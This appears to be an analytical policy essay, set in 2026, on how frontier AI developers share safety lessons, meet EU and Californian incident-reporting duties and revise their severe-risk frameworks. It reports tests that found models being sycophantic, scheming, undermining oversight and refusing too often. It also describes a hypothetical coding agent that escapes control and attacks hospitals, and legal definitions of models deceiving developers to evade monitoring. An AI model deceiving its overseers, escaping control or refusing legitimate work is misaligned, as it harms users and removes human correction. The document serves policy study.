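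The companies also share information that protects their revenue. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three firms were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, which is training a new model on another company's outputs in violation of its terms. American officials estimated that this cost the companies billions of dollars in annual profit. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, also told a Congressional subcommittee that such copying leads to the loss of safeguards, which is the safety reason behind OpenAI's own ban on it. The companies have both commercial and safety reasons to stop the copying, but their willingness to cooperate against a common competitor is weak evidence that they would share a lesson that embarrassed one of them.

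### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's tests in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, and OpenAI (2025) reported its own.

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
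|---|---|---|
| Models tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, undermining oversight | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming |
| Main method | Long simulated conversations run by a Claude-based agent | OpenAI's existing tests, with few changes |
| Access | Public API, with some outside filters relaxed | Public API, with some outside filters relaxed |

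Because the companies relaxed those filters, the tests examined the models themselves and not the protection that customers would have had.

For its largest test, Anthropic gave its agent 250 starting prompts. The agent held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A Claude model scored them, usually with the tested model's identity hidden. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sports event, when their system prompt encouraged cooperation, and the simulated user usually only had to ask. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. Some models at first challenged a user's apparent delusions but began to encourage them after a few turns. However, o3 was too cautious in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

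OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at following the system prompt when a user tried to override it, but were less resistant to jailbreaks than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests of how often models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful. o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

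Neither set of results ranks the models fairly. OpenAI's prompts for conflicting instructions came from people who had been attacking OpenAI's own models, so they were probably harder for those models than for Claude. Anthropic couldn't see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and it tested Claude without extended reasoning. Still, both companies published results that favoured their competitor. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall, which makes it less likely that Anthropic chose or presented its tests to favour its own models.

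It is harder to show that the exercise changed anything. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing priorities, though it valued unusual scenarios that it had not been testing. Anthropic wrote that it had learned about its models' limitations and improved its tools. Neither company identified a resulting change to a model. All six models were already on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results came out, so the tests could not have delayed any of those launches.

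No second round is known to have been published. The two companies came close to arranging one in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese summary of that report, gives the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding, and neither company would have kept the other's data. It would have covered only models already on the market, the same limitation as in the first round.

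Accounts of what happened next conflict. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reported that negotiations were continuing in September. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan's account is weak evidence because it relied on another outlet's summary of the reporting.

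### Why companies hesitate to share

Trade secrets are the most obvious obstacle. A competitor that tests a model learns where it is strong and how its safeguards fail, and could use the model's answers to train its own. The proposed ban on keeping data would have addressed the risk of training, and limiting tests to models on sale would have protected unreleased work. The Forum's rules on permitted use serve a similar purpose. Reuters reported that the parties had discussed having staff observe evaluators who work inside a company and stopping those evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Such rules can protect secrets, but an observer may discourage employees from speaking openly.

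Liability is a subtler problem with cross-testing. If a company releases a model after a competitor has warned it in writing that the model helps people build weapons, and somebody is hurt, the warning may become evidence in court. Elon Musk, who supports cross-testing, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan concludes that voluntary testing is unstable because a company can avoid creating such a record by staying out, and that requiring every company to take part would remove this advantage. That is a good argument for a common duty, though Ehsan also warns that two dominant companies certifying each other could keep out smaller rivals without making anyone safer.

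The Frontier Model Forum would address liability differently, by having governments ensure that sharing information does not by itself trigger a duty to report an incident. Otherwise, companies would share less. This is reasonable as long as the protection covers only the act of sharing, so that a company required to report an incident must still do so after telling its competitors.

Competition law makes companies cautious about sharing because regulators may suspect collusion when rivals exchange confidential information. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance, and its narrow categories help by excluding prices and product plans. But in June 2026 its director, Meserole, was still asking for clear guidance on what companies could share under antitrust and export control law. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to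 government agencies.

The Forum keeps jailbreaks in a private channel because criminals could reuse published attack methods, and it plans to share some safety tools that it considers too sensitive to publish. This does part of what Longpre and colleagues wanted a shared reporting centre to do, but only for six companies. The Forum intends to try sharing with other leading developers, which would protect more users but also give more people access to the methods.

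### Reporting duties in Europe

Companies decide what to share with one another, but they must comply with reporting laws. According to the Frontier Model Forum, sharing is continuous and goes both ways, while an incident report goes to an authority after a particular event.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since 2 August 2025, it has required providers of such models to assess and reduce these risks, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

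A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The Code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines, which run from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

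| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Frontier Model Forum objects to short deadlines set as if a company had already found the cause. Reporting in stages largely meets this objection, because the first report can be brief and the analysis can follow.

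The Code also requires signatories to revise their safety frameworks. A provider must assess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework is inadequate or that its staff are not following it. The provider must give each new version a date, a version number and an explanation of what changed and why, and deliver that version to the AI Office within five business days.

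A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can be a reason for an early assessment. A failure at one company can therefore oblige another to review its own rules, which is close to what the three companies hoped for in 2022. But the other company has to learn of the failure first, and the incident report goes to the authorities, not to other providers.

The Code can change too. The Act requires the AI Office to encourage the Code's review and adaptation, especially as technical standards emerge, but sets no date for this.

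### Reporting duties in California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

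Any covered developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

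A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If any critical incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The public does not see these reports, because California exempts them from its public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. Anonymising the summary will protect companies' secrets and details of attacks, but other providers may learn little from it if it leaves out how the failures happened.

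The penalties differ greatly between Europe and California. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including when the developer breaks its own published framework. A company's voluntary promises can therefore become legally enforceable.

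### One incident under both laws

Suppose a large provider has signed the European Code and its model exceeds both computing thresholds. A customer's coding agent, built on that model, escapes the customer's control and attacks hospital systems in France and California. A patient dies in each place. The provider learns on 1 December 2026 that its model was involved and resolves the incident on 20 December.

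| Deadline | Report | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December | To an appropriate authority, such as the police, under Californian law | If people are still in imminent danger |
| 3 December | First report to the AI Office | If the disruption to the hospital is serious and irreversible |
| 6 December | First report to the AI Office | If the attack is a serious cybersecurity breach but the 2-day rule does not apply |
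| 11 December | First report to the AI Office | If only the 10-day rule for deaths applies |
| 16 December | To California's Office of Emergency Services | Loss of control caused a death |
| Four weeks after the first European report | Update to the AI Office | If the incident is still unresolved |
| 18 February 2027 | Final report to the AI Office | 60 days after the incident ended |

In practice, the provider would probably send the AI Office one report by the earliest date that might apply. It would not need the four-week update, because even if it sent the first report on 3 December, the update would be due on 31 December, after the incident had ended. It should also assess whether its safety framework is still adequate, without waiting for the annual review.

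If the agent had stolen patients' records and nobody had been hurt, the provider would still have to report a serious breach to the AI Office within five days. It might not have to report the theft to California, where the duty would apply only if the theft caused more than $1 billion in damage or the model had deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

California's law also does not cover some failures that have led providers to revise their practices. The attack in Tumbler Ridge killed eight people, well below the law's threshold of 50, and did not involve loss of control over a model. A sycophantic update would not normally qualify either. In Europe, a provider might have to report such a case if it had good reason to suspect that its model contributed to a death or serious harm to health. The European definition covers more of the everyday harm that providers learn about after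 release, though proving that a chatbot contributed to it can be very difficult.

### Enforcement, future duties and voluntary promises

California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties since January 2026. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. Both powers are too new for there to be much of an enforcement record by December. Confidential reporting will also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a year with few publicly known incidents means that few occurred, that companies reported them poorly, or that companies fixed problems privately.

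New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it resembles California's law and applies to developers with revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must review their frameworks every year and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315.

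The White House accord of 29 September 2026 creates no comparable duty. According to CNBC, it is voluntary and encourages AI companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would let it continue. A company that ignores the accord may be embarrassed, but it doesn't risk a fine.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned their own standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but were now using FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, as their model. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.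 Federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. If the AI body had neither mandatory membership nor government supervision, a company that disliked a decision could leave.

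## Do revisions of the frameworks for severe risk tighten or loosen them?

Revisions have mostly tightened the rules on what companies publish and loosened their commitments to act. Because one revision can tighten some parts of a framework and loosen others, it helps to compare the old and new text on what triggers action (usually a capability threshold, a set level of dangerous ability), what the company must then do, who decides, and what the public learns.

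Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the easiest framework to follow, because each version since the second comes with a list of changes.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published version 1.0 in September 2023. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes the original as a set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, because it was hard to say what models several generations away would need.

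Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels, which meant the company had to wait if its safeguards were not ready.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the versions before 2026 kept this commitment but changed much around it.

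| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Adds a threshold for models that significantly advance AI development | Tighter |
| 2.0 | Adds internal reports on capabilities and safeguards, with public overviews | Tighter |
| 2.0 | Allows six months of post-training improvements between full assessments, instead of three | Looser |
| 2.0 | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own prompts more testing, not automatically stricter safeguards | Looser |
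| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | Tighter |
| 2.1 | Drops the promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time a model reaches the current one | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |

Some of the looser rules came from experience. Anthropic found that assessing models every three months pushed its teams to run tests often instead of improving them. This is plausible, though the company published no figures to support it.

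The change in version 2.2 is harder to accept as a lesson learned. Anthropic argued that ASL-3 mainly protects against large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. Neither argument depended on a recent discovery, and Anthropic narrowed the security standard just as it was about to apply, in the same month that the company first activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

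### The end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic completely rewrote its framework in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It had made four smaller revisions by July.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
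| What triggers action? | A model reaches a threshold, or Anthropic cannot show that it is far enough below one | Thresholds still call for planned measures, but a duty to delay also depends on competitors |
| What must Anthropic do? | Have the required safeguards ready, or hold back the model | Carry out its own plans and publish its reasoning; delay in two situations |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case relies heavily on comparison with competitors |
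| What does the public learn? | Overviews of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, a roadmap of goals and, in some cases, an outside review |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outside trustees that elects members of Anthropic's board.

In the new risk reports, Anthropic covers all the models on sale and some that only staff use, and explains why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also disclose where its practices departed from the previous report. The new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates. Anthropic calls these "public goals" rather than hard commitments. An outside reviewer sees a nearly unredacted version of each risk report and publishes a judgement on it, including whether the public version's redactions were reasonable.

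An appendix contains what remains of the duty to pause. Both situations concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
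- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither duty covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic considers this case likely enough to prepare for, and it was the reason for the rewrite. Each duty also applies only when the company has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Version 2.2, by contrast, required the company to show that a model was safe enough before going ahead.

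City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The policy is looser than that, because the first duty also ends if a competitor will soon develop such a model. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic may pause in other cases too. The policy says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which states an intention but leaves the decision to the company.

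### Did Anthropic have good reasons?

The first of Anthropic's two main reasons was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was clearly low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but found that its own doubt made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act.

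This is a good reason to replace fixed test scores with a fuller argument about risk, but not to drop the pause, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has more cause for caution.

The second reason is that no company can meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, says that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

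Under the old policy, a company that could not meet a standard had to stop. So the case for the rewrite depends on whether the world would be safer if one company stopped while others continued. Anthropic says it might not be, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one developer pauses and the others don't change, the total falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. The pause does more harm than good only if it raises the risk from each of the other four above about 2.5%. If the developer that pauses had a risk of only 0.5%, its pause removes less risk, and the threshold for the others falls to about 2.1%.

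Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest if its own models are much safer than its competitors' and its research or example makes those competitors safer. Both may be true, but every developer has an incentive to believe them about itself, and Anthropic did not publish an estimate of either.

Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions, and called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He argued that readers have to trust Anthropic because it can change the contents at any time.

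An Anthropic employee answered part of this criticism in a personal defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noting that the company had always been able to revise the policy and that earlier versions had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. The earlier wording rebuts the charge that Anthropic broke its own rules, but it is a weaker answer to people who read "public commitment" on the first page and made plans on that basis.

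The charge that Anthropic dropped the commitment because it had become burdensome is broadly right about the motive. By its own account, the company had put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost, and the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It acted because it expected the next levels to be much harder to meet, and possibly impossible to meet alone. But it changed the rule openly before the rule was due to apply, which is better than keeping the rule and ignoring it.

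The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, reached a similar view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments a company won't follow. It also valued the roadmap and risk reports, though these still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

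### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two large developers changed their frameworks before Anthropic did, at least on competitors. OpenAI added an exception tied to rivals' releases in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite.

| | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | Ratings from low to critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy | High and critical thresholds in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
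| What must OpenAI do? | Release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards; stop developing any still rated critical | Put sufficient safeguards in place before releasing a high-capability model, and during development for a critical one |
| Who decides? | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group; the board can overrule them | OpenAI's leaders, advised by the same group; a board committee oversees them |
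| What if a rival takes more risk? | No exception | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |

The change in the second row is smaller than it looks. The 2023 limit of "medium" applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a very capable model if the safeguards were good enough. Version 2 is clearer because it rates a model's abilities and its safeguards separately.

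Removing persuasion loosened this framework. OpenAI moved the subject to its usage policy and Model Spec, which do not stop a launch when a model reaches a threshold. It later brought the subject back, as harmful manipulation, in the Frontier Governance Framework.

OpenAI's clause on rivals applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before adjusting its own requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the real-world danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

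OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's exception. OpenAI keeps its requirement unless a rival has released a system and OpenAI announces a change. Anthropic's duty to pause applies only while it has good evidence about its competitors, so the duty can lapse without an announcement. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and "overall risk" is hard to measure. If several companies had the same clause, each could justify lowering its standards by pointing to the last one that did, and every step might look small. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause.

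Google DeepMind issued its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the February 2025 revision, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. In September 2025, it widened the framework by extending safety reviews to some large internal uses of models that can speed up AI research and by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework five months earlier, so the two companies, with much the same evidence, moved in opposite directions that year on whether a model's power to influence people belongs among the severe risks.

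OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the rewrite to GPT-6 Astra nearing the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing costs of the work being monitored. OpenAI is not known to have published a new text by early December. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company applied the existing framework when it decided on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold.

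OpenAI's practice changed in the meantime. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's three-stage safeguards of November, which include safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This is stricter than a single decision at launch. However, the post says only that the internal safety group "may" review these decisions and that the board committee may oversee them, so a new framework would need to specify when review and oversight are required.

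### A threshold that kept moving

After February 2026, the threshold Anthropic revised most was the one for AI that can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of AI researchers. The danger is that better models would help build still better ones faster than people could check them.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the earlier rate, if automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

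Doubling the rate of progress is a high threshold because progress compounds. If a model's effective compute (its computing power, adjusted for more efficient methods) usually grows by a factor of g in a year, at twice the rate it grows by a factor of g². In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, so g is 9 and the threshold is 81. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because twice the effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

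Version 3.4 also clarified how the threshold applies when AI only offsets a slowdown. If AI progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI's help, but AI tools doubled it and so kept it steady, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. AI would be making a dramatic difference, but nothing would suggest that progress was about to accelerate out of control. This is consistent with the threshold's purpose, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach in such a case, and Anthropic added it in July 2026, when its own figures were already close to the threshold.

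The other changes between versions 3.1 and 3.4 tightened some rules and loosened others. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions. But it also lets the company share the full risk report with as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, so fewer people can notice if the public version leaves out something important. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information as reasons for this change.

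### What the risk reports have shown

Anthropic published its first risk report with version 3.0 of its policy. METR reviewed the section on automated research, although the policy did not yet require a review. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of the review in May. It expected Anthropic to make the changes to the public report that the updated version anticipated, so Anthropic was apparently willing to correct the text.

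The second report came out on 14 August and is 186 pages long. According to a personal blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised its earlier rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, after finding a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

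The classifier gap is the best argument so far for these reports. ASL-3 depended on those classifiers, and for most of a year the protection was weaker than Anthropic believed. The duty to report departures from past practice revealed this, though late, and a rule that only required safeguards would not have.

The reports also show what "a strong argument" looks like in place of a checklist. The chapter on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that any harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Readers can challenge each claim separately, which is an advantage over a single verdict. But terms such as "somewhat likely" have no numbers attached, so it is hard to tell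 how many claims would have to fail before Anthropic had to do something different. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

When thezvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not used its new power to request an outside review of the August report. METR again reviewed the section on automated research, this time as part of a wider investigation that gave it access to the report's private version. It published its review on 5 November, twelve weeks after the report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

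Anthropic and METR disagreed over a very small difference. Anthropic had written that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

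No measurement is precise enough to settle the matter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's wider investigation found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Applied to the same example, that range gives a gain of between 27-fold and 470-fold. Staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, which shows either how far productivity can differ from the rate of progress or how unreliable such self-reports are. METR's staff also read the evidence differently. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

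Anthropic had complained about this ambiguity in February, and the new policy did not remove it. But the revised rules let an outsider see the figures and publish a disagreement.

### Crossing the threshold in November 2026

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared in the documents for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. The 2 November version had said that the company "may imminently meet" it. The 10 November version said that it had, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to Zinner. The system card for Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that the company did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the second way of meeting the threshold concerns the pace of progress across models and can take expected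 progress into account.

Acting on a forecast is sensible here, since progress can be measured only after the research that caused it, but outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing predictions for future models, and Anthropic did not specify in the filing which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported just before the listing that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the filing, the company confirms that it considers the threshold met. No page on Anthropic's site is known to announce an activation, and Zinner found no separate notice there on 12 November. A safety policy should be the first place to look for such a decision, ahead of a document for investors.

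*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the listing raised more than $81 billion. A statement that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research warns investors of a danger, but it may also attract them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accused the company of privately presenting self-improving AI to investors as its competitive advantage. His accusation does not mean the determination is wrong, and a company has legal reasons to be careful about what it writes in a prospectus.

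Meeting the threshold triggers Anthropic's planned measures. They include ambitious research on security, central records of all critical AI development with automated searches for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and systematic tests of Claude's tendencies. Another measure is internal testing that finds jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does, which the company says it achieved in October with Anvil.

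The rule on outside review is less certain to apply. It covers a risk report that is heavily redacted and includes "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold. Anthropic says it met the threshold through expected progress, not through a current model, so it could argue that its next report needs no outside review. It may not want to, since METR is already working inside the company.

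The duty to pause probably does not apply either. It applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk. Under the principle in version 2.2, the company would have had to show that the required safeguards were in place before training or deploying further. The February rewrite therefore made a practical difference in less than nine months.

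Anthropic slowed down in some respects, although its policy did not require it to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

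Version 3.4 contains no such wait, and no later version is known to have appeared by early December. Anthropic said in its early November filing that it was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. The waiting period would be a good clause to add first, because it does not depend on what competitors do and an internal evaluator could check it by comparing two dates.

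## Can a provider keep learning from release when one failure could be severe?

Iterative deployment depends on a provider being able to correct a fault after people have encountered it. OpenAI did this when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. The method is much harder to defend if a fault could kill many people the first time it appears, or if a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it.

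### The case for learning from release

The argument depends on OpenAI's belief that AI progresses continuously, so that a developer can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. If AI went suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, a developer could learn little about the dangerous system from the harmless ones before it. OpenAI argues that it could then only practise for the dangerous system by treating each model with more caution than its abilities seemed to require, as it did with GPT-2 in 2019.

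If progress is continuous, a developer that is too cautious about a weak model can miss a chance to learn while the harm is fairly small, and may face the same problem later with a stronger model. Everyone else has less time to adapt. Teachers and banks, for example, may not get used to convincing machine-written text before it becomes much harder to recognise. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It says the launch of ChatGPT divided the field between people who expected continuous progress and saw a chance to learn, and people who expected a jump and saw a setback for safety.

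Experience since 2020 supports the claim that providers learn things from release that they do not learn from tests. OpenAI had not prepared for medical spam, and it had no launch test for flattery. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives a newer example. Models that often reason about whether someone is testing them respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, although one would expect them to behave better in tests. The tests had made ignoring warnings look more common than it was, and OpenAI could discover that only by comparing the tests with real use.

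Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, made a related argument about safety rules rather than models. He argued that companies should publish rough commitments, try them out and improve them, because research alone could take decades to produce mature ones. He acknowledged that mature industries do not usually manage risk this way. He suggested that critics worry less about missing rigour and more about how often a company revises its rules and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed. A rough rule can give false reassurance, but it can't do direct damage, such as attacking a computer network, as a rough model can. One can therefore support publishing rules early and still demand much stronger evidence before a company releases a powerful model.

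### Objections and replies

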